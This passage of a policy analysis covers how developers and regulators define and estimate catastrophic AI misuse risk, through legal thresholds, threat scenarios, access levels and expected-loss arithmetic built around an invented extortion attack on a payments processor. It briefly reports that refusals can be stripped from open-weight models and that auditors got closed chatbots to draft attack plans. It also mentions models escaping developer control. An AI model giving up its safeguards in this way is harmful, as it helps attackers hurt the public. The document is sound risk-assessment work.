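| SB 53 | Foreseeable and material | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Those the model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| RAISE Act | Foreseeable and material | The same four | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Foreseeable and material | The same four, plus any "cyber weapon" | The same, plus help with a cyber weapon |
| Anthropic's draft, as CNA reports it | Foreseeable and imminent | Biological | Cyberattacks, with no condition reported |

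All four use the figures of 50 people and 1 billion dollars, and all four also cover a model that escapes its developer's control.

The word *foreseeable* excludes harms that nobody could reasonably have predicted. Under American negligence law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated that general kind of harm. If courts read these laws the same way, a developer can't escape them by failing to imagine an attack that its competitors have already written about.

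*Material* excludes risks too small to matter, but none of the published texts gives a probability threshold. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, which is one expected death a year. One assessor might call the risk immaterial because the attack is very unlikely, while another might call it material because so many people could die. Anthropic's word, *imminent*, is narrower. An attack that would take criminals two years to prepare could be a material risk today but not an imminent one.

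A model can *materially contribute* to a harm without being its only or main cause, for example by supplying one difficult step out of ten. If attackers only used it to correct the spelling in a ransom note, it probably did not materially contribute.

California, New York and the House bill also exclude information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). The baseline is therefore what people can find without foundation models, so a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same information but not to a rival's chatbot. The FRONTIER Act makes this less clear, because it replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". If help from a free open-weight model counts as publicly available, a developer could defend its own model by pointing to that one.

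The numerical limits also have some odd effects. An attack that seriously injures 45 people and destroys property worth 900 million dollars falls below both limits, because the laws don't combine injuries with property damage. A fraud that takes 1,000 dollars from each of two million people costs 2 billion dollars, but a court might treat it as two million separate incidents, each below the limit. Under both the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, a fall in share prices doesn't count as lost property.

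### Working backwards from an outcome

These definitions specify how large a harm to look for but give little detail on how it might come about. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 version of a policy first published in 2025, sets out a method for working this out. Meta begins with a list of catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each outcome, its staff and outside experts look for threat scenarios that might be enough to produce it. They then work out which abilities a model would need to contribute, and design tests for those abilities.

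One listed outcome, for example, is large-scale harm from the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software. In this scenario, a model finds flaws that would take human experts a month or more to discover, and does so with much less money or time. Evaluators then test whether the model can reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.

Meta starts from outcomes because they change more slowly than models do. It includes a risk only if it meets four criteria.

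The outcome must be *plausible*, meaning someone can identify a causal path to it and define a scenario testers can simulate. This requirement keeps the work practical but could exclude a serious danger just because nobody yet knows how to test for it. Meta partly deals with this by keeping a separate group of outcomes that need more research.

It must be *catastrophic*, with large, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. Meta gives no numerical threshold for these effects, and its descriptions of cyber outcomes refer only to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss".

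The outcome must be *net new*, meaning that existing tools, without general-purpose AI, could not produce it at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims and payments, and its owner, UnitedHealth, put the cost for that year at about 3 billion dollars. "Criminals cripple a payments company" is therefore not a net new outcome, but it might become one if the criminals were much less skilled or spent much less.

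Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel its effects immediately or no feasible measure can repair them. This excludes harms that build up gradually, which Meta says it handles through other processes.

The 2026 version keeps the order of work, the four criteria and the concern with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It adds loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The 2025 cyber scenarios involved a break-in at a fully patched company network with the best available protection, but the new ones involve security that is typical for that kind of network. This is a stricter standard for the developer, because a model that can defeat only ordinary defences can now cause concern.

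The 2026 cyber scenarios also use a stricter baseline than the one the Frontier Model Forum attributed to Meta in 2025, which counted other AI models among the tools an attacker already has. They compare the attacker's costs with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so a rival's release can't remove a scenario from the list.

Meta's framework currently leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the California and New York laws include. But its cyber scenarios include attacks directed by people, which those laws may not cover.

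The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a separate commitment to write scenarios. Developers sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Signatories must identify the systemic risks that a model poses, and they must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They write scenarios for each risk, deciding how many they need and in how much detail, then use them to model the risk and estimate its probability and severity. The code has no equivalent of the thresholds of 50 people or a billion dollars, so signatories have more freedom to decide which harms are grave enough, but they also have more to justify.

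In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). Its second public draft, of January 2025, recommends that before training a model, developers write down who might misuse it and for what, judge how bad each misuse would be, and estimate the model's abilities from those of existing models. Meta's method alone could miss an ability that nobody has yet connected to a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to work forwards from abilities as well as backwards from outcomes is a sensible precaution against this.

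### What a usable scenario contains

A scenario is usable if two teams that read it separately would run roughly the same tests. The table lists the information a scenario needs to meet this standard, using an invented attack as an example. In the example, criminals use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets paying customers' software send requests to the model on the developer's computers.

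| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Actor: number, skill, money and time | Six criminals with experience of payment fraud. One is a competent programmer, but none can find unknown software flaws. They have a few hundred thousand dollars and six months. |
| Goal | To extort money from a payments processor by stopping its systems |
| Access to the model | Several paid API accounts, opened under false names. The group doesn't have the model's parameters. |
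| Human direction | The criminals choose the target, check the model's work and decide when to attack. |
| Steps where help matters | Finding a way into the processor's network, adapting malicious software to avoid detection, and reaching the systems that settle payments |
| Steps where it matters little | Recruiting members and collecting the ransom |
| Existing defences | The developer's refusals, account checks and monitoring; the processor's security and backups; banks' ability to send payments by another route |
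| Outcome | The processor and its customers lose 2 billion dollars. |

Evaluators have to specify the actor in enough detail to show where it would get stuck without the model. "A criminal group" is too vague, because it could mean anything from two teenagers to an organisation with its own software engineers. The model's help with finding a way into a network would add little if the group could already do that, and it wouldn't be enough for the attack to succeed if the group would still fail at the next step.

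How the attackers access the model determines which safeguards they face. These six attackers have to get past account checks and monitoring. If the model were open-weight, they would face neither, and the assessor would have to write a different scenario.

As with DNA screening, the assessor should list a defence only if these attackers would encounter it. A payments processor may have documented excellent backups but never tried to restore its whole system from them. The assessor should record what is known about each defence and who is responsible for it.

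### The example under each definition

This attack would probably fall outside the definitions in California and New York, even though it looks like the kind of event that the laws on catastrophic risk are meant to cover. It costs twice the threshold, hits one company in one incident, and is foreseeable enough that Meta's policy describes something very similar.

Some of the loss might not count toward the threshold. Money the criminals take is lost property, and destroyed data probably is too, since the published definitions include intangible property. It is less clear whether "damage to, or loss of, property" covers the sales that shops miss while they can't accept cards. If those sales made up half of the 2 billion dollars and didn't count, the rest would not exceed the threshold.

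The larger problem is that the criminals take part in the attack themselves. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the example, six people closely supervise the model. The weapons clause doesn't apply either, because it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. And the model hasn't evaded its developer's control just because a customer lied to it.

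The clause seems to be aimed at AI agents that act alone. One could argue that it also covers the attack, because "oversight" means supervision by someone trying to prevent harm. But the laws also include the words "intervention" and "supervision", and a criminal who steers a model does both.

If the six criminals had given the model a target and left it to work unsupervised, the same loss might have counted under these two laws. A developer that wrote scenarios only for the harms the laws define would therefore study the unsupervised attack and skip the supervised one. The supervised attack may well be more dangerous, because the criminals can correct the model's mistakes.

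The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap. It covers a model that provides non-public assistance in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", whoever directs the attack. Malicious software that the model has adapted to avoid detection would probably qualify. But the bill's definitions don't include "cyber weapon", and if the group got in with stolen passwords and shut down the systems with the processor's own administrative tools, it would be hard to identify a weapon.

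Anthropic's draft bill would cover the example if its wording matches the press reports, which mention a cyberattack without any condition about human oversight. The government would still have to show that the risk was imminent before it could block the model. In the policy paper behind the bill, Anthropic (2026) lists offensive cyber operations as one of four risk categories but recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. According to Baker Botts, the bill uses language from California's AI laws. If it also uses their condition about human oversight, the example would again fall outside the definition.

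The EU's code covers the example most easily, since its cyberattack category includes making such attacks easier for malicious people to carry out. Assessors would do best to treat the American definitions as a minimum. Developers must include the scenarios that meet them, but other attacks can also be worth studying.

### Choosing a few scenarios to stand for many

Five kinds of attacker, four kinds of access and six routes to harm already make 120 combinations. Nobody can test them all properly, so the assessor has to choose a few that represent the rest.

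One way to choose scenarios is to group those that depend on the same difficult step and would meet the same safeguards. An attack on a payments processor and one on a stock exchange might both depend on getting into a well-defended network unnoticed, so testing that step gives the assessor evidence about both. Within each group, the assessor picks the scenario that is hardest to defend against, so that a good result there is also some evidence about the easier ones.

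The hardest scenario for one test may not be the hardest for another. A skilled attacker is usually better at getting round safeguards, but an unskilled attacker may gain more from the model because there is more they can't do without it. The group in the running example can't represent a lone beginner or a team of professional intruders. Meta handles this in its chemical and biological scenarios by varying the attacker's skill together with the severity of the weapon. The scenarios range from small groups of limited skill with known, medium-impact agents to well-resourced experts developing new agents.

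An assessor who tests only some of the candidate scenarios should record which others each one represents, and why. If an attack on a payments processor stands in for one on a stock exchange, for example, a reviewer can then object that the exchange has a weakness the processor lacks. Without that record, a reviewer can see that the assessor tested five of 120 scenarios but must guess how the assessor dealt with the other 115.

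Under the NRC's test, a defender must be able to defeat on its own the attackers it can reasonably be expected to handle. For a developer that sells access through an API, these should include criminals who split a suspicious task across false accounts and use published methods to get around refusals, because the developer controls its accounts, filters and monitoring.

The scenarios should include foreign intelligence services, even if the developer needs government help to defend against them. Meta includes state actors in its threat scenarios, and Anthropic describes model parameters as high-value targets for them. A developer that plans to publish the parameters must fully assess the risk from state actors before release.

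Ideally, a public authority would decide which attacks a developer must defeat, because a developer has an incentive to leave out those it can't stop. Until an authority does, the developer can keep two lists, one of the attacks it considers credible and one of those it commits to defeating. The Government Accountability Office wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to separate the same two judgements. If an attack appears only on the first list, the developer should name who is supposed to stop it.

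### Attacks that nobody has imagined

So far, the assessor has been choosing from scenarios that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the ones nobody has. It divides possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. Ordinary risk analysis works best on the last group because there are records of those events. The paper argues that the greatest difficulty with frontier AI is that analysts can't assign a probability to an event that isn't on their list.

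The *Lucretius problem* is the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It is named after the Roman poet, who remarked that people take the largest thing they have seen to be the largest there is. The Fukushima operator's tsunami estimate is a fair example of what can result.

Their remedy is to have one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a second group, of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results. Each time the groups repeat the process, they should think of some events they had not imagined before.

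The mathematics begins with a standard insurance model. The total loss over a period *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that period and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected loss is the expected number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss. The difficulty is that nobody can estimate either figure for an event they haven't thought of.

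Suppose the world faces three kinds of catastrophe. The first has happened before. It occurs on average once in 20 years and costs 1 billion dollars each time, or 50 million a year. People have imagined the second, but it hasn't happened yet. It occurs on average once in 100 years and costs 10 billion dollars, or 100 million a year. Nobody has imagined the third, which occurs on average once in 200 years and costs 30 billion dollars, or 150 million a year.

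The true expected loss is 300 million dollars a year. An analyst who relies on history alone would estimate 50 million. Including the imagined catastrophe raises the estimate to 150 million, which is still only half the true figure.

Carpenter and colleagues claim that, under reasonable assumptions, their process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. The invented case supports this, but only because the underwriters estimated the imagined catastrophe correctly. If they had thought it ten times as likely as it is, they would have put it at 1 billion dollars a year and the total at 1.05 billion. That total would be 750 million too high, a larger error than the 250 million by which the estimate from history fell short. Imagining more events makes the list more complete, but it improves the estimate only if someone can judge the new events reasonably well. For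 catastrophic misuse of AI, there are few outcomes to check such judgements against.

In the paper's main precedent, a federal terrorism insurance programme required American insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta. The government specified the street corner and wind direction. This shows that insurers can estimate losses from an event that has never happened. But the quoted instructions cover only the losses, not the likelihood of the attack, which is probably harder to estimate for AI misuse.

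The case for keeping the writers and the estimators independent is stronger. Carpenter and colleagues derive it from their model, but there are also everyday reasons for it. People who have spent weeks on a vivid story tend to find it believable, so they would probably overestimate its probability. Psychologists have long known that added detail can make a story seem more likely, even though it can only make the story less likely. Writers may also drop a strange scenario because they expect the estimators to laugh at it. And if the writers work for the developer, they may prefer scenarios that its model will pass.

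With complete separation, an underwriter who knows little about AI may misread a scenario. The paper therefore recommends "thick" narratives, which describe in detail the causes of the harm and what might prevent or limit it. The detail gives estimators more information, but it also makes it easier to confuse the story with the danger it represents. Six criminals attacking one processor in a particular week is extremely unlikely, so an estimator should be asked about the whole class of attacks that the story represents.

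It is also hard to tell whether the process is reaching the unimagined events, because a team can produce a hundred new scenarios that are all variations on one idea. A method ecologists use to estimate fish populations could help a little. Suppose two teams working separately each write 20 scenarios, and 10 appear on both lists. If every scenario were equally easy to think of, the total number of possible scenarios would be about 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people who have read the same news and seen the same films will overlook the same things. A small overlap is therefore good evidence that the list is incomplete, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that nothing is missing.

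### How scenarios go wrong

A scenario copied from a past attack is the easiest to write, but it may understate how much a model could help an attacker. In the attack on Change Healthcare, the criminals used stolen login details to get in through a remote-access portal that didn't require a second form of identification. They took that route because it was easy without a frontier model. A test that used the same route would probably show low uplift, because the model could add little at that step. A group with a much better tool might choose a target that earlier criminals had found too difficult.

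Assessors should still use past attacks as evidence that a certain amount of damage is possible, and of how victims respond and how long repairs take. But they should reconsider what the attackers did, asking at each step what the group would try if the skill it lacked suddenly became easy to acquire.

A scenario can also be so narrow that passing it proves little. Suppose it specifies five independent details, such as the type of software and the method of entry, and each applies to half of all relevant attacks. Only 1 attack in 32 would match all five, and a model that can't help with those attacks may still help with many of the rest. Meta's threshold for software flaws is open to a similar objection. It is based on flaws that would take experts a month to find, so a model that found hundreds of flaws that would each take a week would not meet it, even though those flaws might be more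 dangerous together.

An assessor can reduce the problem by fixing the attacker's resources and goal but leaving the route open, as the NRC does with its mock attackers. Testers can then look for the route on which the model helps most. Different testers will find different routes, which makes results harder to compare across models, so it makes sense to keep a few fixed tasks as well.

The opposite failure is to publish too much. An attacker can learn from a complete scenario which route experts consider promising, where earlier groups got stuck, and perhaps which defences the experts regard as weak. Meta publishes its outcomes, short versions of its scenarios and examples of the abilities that concern it. It withholds the individual steps and the full list of abilities while it works out how to balance openness with security.

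That is a reasonable limit, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a scenario is too narrow or too close to a past attack. In the running example, a developer could safely publish the type of attacker, the goal, the kind of access and the estimated loss. It should withhold the exact tasks testers gave the model and the points at which monitoring would raise an alarm. The RAISE Act allows developers to redact published documents for reasons such as public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

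## Estimating the harm of a model that has no fixed site

A chemical plant's worst-case release is fairly easy to calculate because the plant stays in one place. Its inventory limits how much gas can escape, a map shows who lives within range, and one operator is responsible for everything on the site. The EPA's method relies on all of this, and the NRC's relies on much of it, since it requires a known company to defend known equipment.

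An AI model is a large file of parameters and the software that runs it. Copying the file doesn't use up the original, so there is no equivalent of the largest tank. Customers can reach a model from almost any country, and anyone who gets hold of the parameters can retrain it for purposes that the developer never listed. The people in danger may live far from the developer's computers. If criminals in one country use a model hosted in a second country to shut down a payments processor in a third, most of the harm occurs in the third.

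### What survives of the nuclear analogy

Officials and commentators often compare AI with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that this comparison is misdirecting AI policy. A nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while the harm from AI comes later, when people use a released model maliciously. She quotes two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the public release of a tool that anyone can use and improve.

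Her objection also applies to nuclear reactors. If a reactor melts down, the operator's own equipment releases the radiation. A model may work as its developer intended and still help a criminal, so an assessor can't estimate the harm without estimating what strangers will choose to do.

Gibbons keeps one part of the comparison, the danger of giving single individuals enormous responsibility. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. This is a good argument for outside review, but it doesn't help estimate the harm.

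The analogy also works reasonably well for theft. Until a developer publishes a model, its parameters are on known computers that one company guards. An assessor can describe the thieves and stage a mock attack, much as the NRC does.

### Exposure in place of the fence

Once people outside the company can use the model, the assessor needs to know its exposure. There are four common levels.

| Form of access | Who can reach the model | Can the developer see how people use it? | Can the developer undo the release? |
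|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and contractors, and anyone who steals their accounts | Yes, if it monitors its own staff | Yes, unless someone has copied the parameters |
| Trusted access | Vetted users, and anyone who deceives the vetting or takes over an account | Usually, depending on the agreement with the user | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Public API | Anyone who can open an account, including under a false name | Yes, but it may not recognise a task that someone has split across accounts | Yes for future use, but users keep the answers they already have |
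| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers, owned or rented | No, once users run their own copies | No |

These levels of access can overlap. Someone who steals the parameters during internal use has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model, though fewer people steal parameters than download them. A trusted user may also build the model into a product with thousands of customers. The assessor should therefore record who can actually reach the model as well as who is supposed to.

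Open-weight models differ most from the rest, partly because users can get past the built-in safeguards by training the model further, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models. Open-weight and closed models scored about the same for refusing dangerous requests when tested as their developers released them. But one of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 97 points out of 100 to about 3 after someone removed its refusals. Free tools can do this to smaller models within minutes. An assessor who tests only the original version of an open-weight model therefore misses the modified versions that attackers can use.

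### Which models a first major attack might involve

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, links exposure to particular kinds of model. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what led to it. This one examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

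Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explains the reasoning in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* He and his co-authors define a major event by the same casualty and damage figures as the American laws, and he expects it to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. A developer that controls all access to its model can combine training, filters and user monitoring, and Casper thinks the full set makes consistent misuse very difficult. Developers of open-weight models have fewer reliable tools.

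As part of his evidence, he says that a search of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, turns up 15,000 models with their refusals removed, and that removing a model's refusals costs at most a few thousand dollars. Because open-weight models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, he thinks one might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Chemical and biological attacks are harder to predict, because there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far. He mentions a case in India, however, in which people consulted models about making harmful substances such as ricin.

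The evidence that terrorists use well-known closed models is better than the evidence that they use unrestricted ones. Tech Against Terrorism counted over 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models without safeguards, but apart from one extremist chatbot it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using major frontier systems to make bombs more lethal and learn from failed attacks. None of these cases reached the scale of a catastrophe. The article also reports that the Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks.

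Casper could reply that those closed models had poor safeguards, so a fair test of his expectation has to define good safeguards before any attack. Otherwise his expectation would be almost impossible to refute, because any closed model that helped a terrorist would seem poorly safeguarded in hindsight. The Christmas estimate is easier to check, since testers can run the same cyber tests on the new open-weight models.

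### From attackers to expected loss

An assessor who knows who can reach a model can start to estimate harm. For catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, multiply the rate of attempts by the rate of success and the severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same structure and measures severity in casualties. It helps to split the attempts into the number of possible attackers and the share of them who try:

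events per year = actors × share who try in a year × chance of success

expected loss per year = events per year × loss per event

excess risk = expected loss with the model − expected loss without it

Suppose 200 groups resemble the six criminals who want to extort money from a payments processor, and 5 per cent of them try in any year, which makes 10 attempts. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, so we would expect 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. With free use of the model and no safeguards, the chance rises to 1 per cent, which gives 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade.

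The model adds 0.09 attacks a year. At 2 billion dollars each, the excess risk is 180 million dollars a year. (The total with the model is 200 million, but 20 million of that would be there anyway.)

All these inputs are invented, and real estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows how the excess changes when one input is ten times lower or higher and the others stay the same.

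| Input | Starting value | Excess per year if ten times lower | Excess per year if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 200 | $18 million | $1.8 billion |
| Share who try | 5% | $18 million | $1.8 billion |
| Loss per attack | $2 billion | $18 million | $1.8 billion |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | Zero | $1.98 billion |
| Chance of success without it | 0.1% | $198 million | Zero |

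The number of groups, the share who try and the loss per attack have the same effect in the formula, so the one the assessor knows least about matters most. The loss per attack is probably the best known, because there is some evidence from past attacks, such as the one on Change Healthcare. Police and intelligence agencies may know something about the number of groups, but a developer usually doesn't.

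If the baseline chance that criminals succeed without the model is lower than the assessor thought, the excess risk hardly changes, because the baseline loss was already small. But if that chance is ten times higher, the model adds no risk. An assessor who finds very little excess risk should therefore check whether the baseline overstates unaided criminals' chance of success.

The example also assumes that the model changes only the chance of success, but it might lead more groups to try. If the share who try rose from 5 to 10 per cent because of the model, there would be 0.2 attacks a year with it and still 0.01 without it, and the excess would more than double to 380 million dollars. Kempkey and her co-authors think AI-assisted planning will probably increase both attempts and success, though they do not estimate by how much. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*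 is more sceptical and predicts that the effects of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The two views are compatible because many small increases can add up to a large one.

### Why help with one step may change little

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, because an attack usually fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose the criminals have a 5 per cent chance of getting into the processor's network. If they get in, they have a 10 per cent chance of avoiding detection, and if they do both, a 20 per cent chance of reaching the systems that settle payments. Their chance of success is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, the 0.1 per cent in the example. A model that raises the three chances to 20, 20 and 25 per cent increases the chance of success to 1 per cent.

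If the model helped only with the last step, and made it certain, the overall chance of success would rise to just 0.5 per cent. When a step already succeeds half the time, helping with it can at most double the overall chance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies this to biological weapons, where a model may give a lot of help with knowledge but much less with the physical work. If the physical steps almost always fail, even a great deal of help with the others may barely change the overall chance.

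This is reassuring only while the difficult step stays difficult. The calculation also assumes that the attackers have only one way to complete each step. If they had two independent ways into the network, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, they would have almost a 10 per cent chance of getting in. A model could therefore help them by finding a second way in, even if it did not improve the first.

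### What the average hides

In this example, most years cost nothing and an occasional year costs 2 billion dollars. The expected loss of 200 million dollars a year is an average, which can be mistaken for a steady annual cost.

The usual way to model this is a *compound Poisson* process, a simple version of the insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues use in *Dark Speculation*. Attacks happen independently at an average rate λ per year, and each causes a loss drawn from some range. The chance of exactly n attacks in t years is

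P(n) = e^(−λt) × (λt)ⁿ ÷ n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. At 0.1 attacks a year, there is a 90.5 per cent chance of a year with no attack, a 9 per cent chance of one attack and about a 0.5 per cent chance of two or more. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is 63 per cent with the model and 9.5 per cent without it. Most people would probably find these two figures more useful than "180 million dollars a year".

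The average leaves out even more when losses vary. Suppose that 99 attacks in 100 cost 1 billion dollars, but the hundredth spreads to other payment companies and costs 101 billion. The average is still 2 billion per attack, and the expected loss is still 200 million a year, but about half of that loss comes from attacks that happen once in a thousand years. Fifty years of perfect records would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no such attack, and an analyst who relied on them would probably estimate about half the true loss.

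The yearly loss also varies more. In this model its variance equals λ times the average of the squared loss. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, rises from about 0.6 billion to 3.2 billion dollars. An assessor should therefore report the chance of exceeding a few large figures, such as 1, 10 and 100 billion dollars, along with the expected loss.

The assumption that attacks are independent is doubtful for AI. If somebody publishes a way round a popular model's safeguards, many groups can use it in the same week. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) warns that the failure of a single model could cause thousands of losses at once for unrelated companies. Suppose the attacks in the example came in bursts of five, once every 50 years. There would still be 0.1 attacks a year on average, but each burst would cause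 10 billion dollars in losses.

### How exposure changes the estimate

The estimate of 180 million dollars is for a model that all 200 groups can use freely, which works out to 0.9 million dollars per group. If the developer offered only trusted access and four of the groups got through the vetting, the excess would fall to 3.6 million dollars a year. That figure is probably a little low, because groups that can deceive a vetting process are likely to be more capable and determined than the rest.

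For a public API, the estimate of 180 million dollars a year excludes the effect of safeguards. An open-weight model starts from the same estimate, but its safeguards are easy to remove and the developer can't withdraw it. If the developer withdrew the API after six months, the model would have added 0.045 attacks, or 90 million dollars in harm. Over five years, an open-weight version would add 0.45 attacks, or 900 million dollars, if companies' defences didn't improve and no better model replaced it.

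The last condition matters if open-weight models do follow closed ones by about six months. A developer that withheld its parameters would then prevent only the 0.045 attacks expected in those six months, because the groups could afterwards use a rival's model. This is another case of the moving baseline, which carries a danger of risk creep.

### Pricing an attack that has never happened

Governments sometimes need to estimate losses that have no precedent. The hypothetical Atlanta bomb came from a programme that Congress created after the September 2001 attacks to share extreme terrorism losses between the US government and private insurers. In the programme's yearly "data call", the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a detailed attack scenario, and insurers estimate what the attack would cost them and the government (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

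In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and crash it into data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives exact coordinates, describes the buildings and tells insurers to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Insurers must consider property damage, wider economic effects and disability claims. They divide the losses into six categories, which show how much they would pay and how much the government would pay.

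Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than 10 million dollars of income from the relevant kinds of cover, and at least 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond. The whole insurance programme costs the government 4 to 7 million dollars a year. Carpenter and his two co-authors propose a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. They expect it to produce loss estimates, suggest countermeasures and give insurers practice with events they have never seen.

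This is probably an easy way to improve the estimate of loss per event. In the running example, payment companies and their insurers know far more than an AI developer does about what a week without card payments would cost. But an insurer's estimate would leave out sales lost by uninsured shops, and an insurance payment is a poor measure of the harm of a death.

Since the data call covers only losses, it can improve the 2 billion dollar figure in the example but not the 200 groups, the 5 per cent or the 1 per cent. This makes less convincing their argument that the discipline of underwriting would calm excessive fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. An insurer who only has to estimate the loss from a catastrophe can do so accurately even when the catastrophe is very implausible. An AI version of the data call should ask separately about likelihood, and the insurers would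 need help from people who know about attackers and models.

Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off other catastrophes, so a scenario about one group of data centres might greatly understate the harm. They still want to experiment, partly because many people in 2001 thought terrorism was uninsurable.

### Where to stop counting rare disasters

The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, uses probabilities to work out a *maximum probable loss* for each launch, mainly to decide how much insurance the launch company needs. A rocket doesn't stay in one place, and a new design has little or no history of failures.

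The definition, in section 440.3 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is the greatest loss from injury or property damage that one can reasonably expect. A loss to people or property unconnected with the launch counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. For government property, and for government staff involved in the launch, the cut-off is 1 in 100,000.

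Suppose a launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million loss, a 1 in 1 million chance of a $200 million loss and a 1 in 100 million chance of a $5 billion loss. If all the losses fell on the public, the maximum probable loss would be $200 million, because the $5 billion accident is too unlikely to count. It would be only $10 million under the cut-off for government property.

An AI assessor could use the same method, replacing a launch with a year of availability. In the example with varying losses, the 101 billion dollar attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, so it counts under either cut-off, and it would still count if the assessor had overestimated its probability by a factor of 50. The method is fairly robust when a frequency is uncertain but well above the cut-off. It is much less robust when the assessor is unsure how large the worst attack could be, because the result depends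 directly on that figure.

The launch method also has much firmer evidence behind it. Engineers know the rocket's path, its fuel and roughly how its debris would fall, and nobody is aiming it at the most crowded town. For AI misuse, a cut-off of 1 in 10 million would require assessors to distinguish extremely unlikely attacks from very unlikely ones, which nobody can do at present. A cut-off of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 might be more realistic. Any cut-off leaves some disasters out of the calculation, so choosing one also involves deciding how much risk is acceptable.

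### Models that have tried to put numbers on misuse

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed one of the most detailed methods so far. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected loss by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. If the ten active groups in the running example each tried three times a year instead of once, the expected loss would triple.

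*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the risk with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each input would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

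For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates in a Delphi study, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and then estimated again. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts to produce enough estimates for the other scenarios.

The researchers combined the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a value for each input from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values together and records the result. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

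The simulations showed uplift in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI systems of the time. The estimated risk was significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. All four inputs contributed to the increase, and neither beginners nor skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. A developer that watches only for better attacks could therefore miss an increase in the number of attacks.

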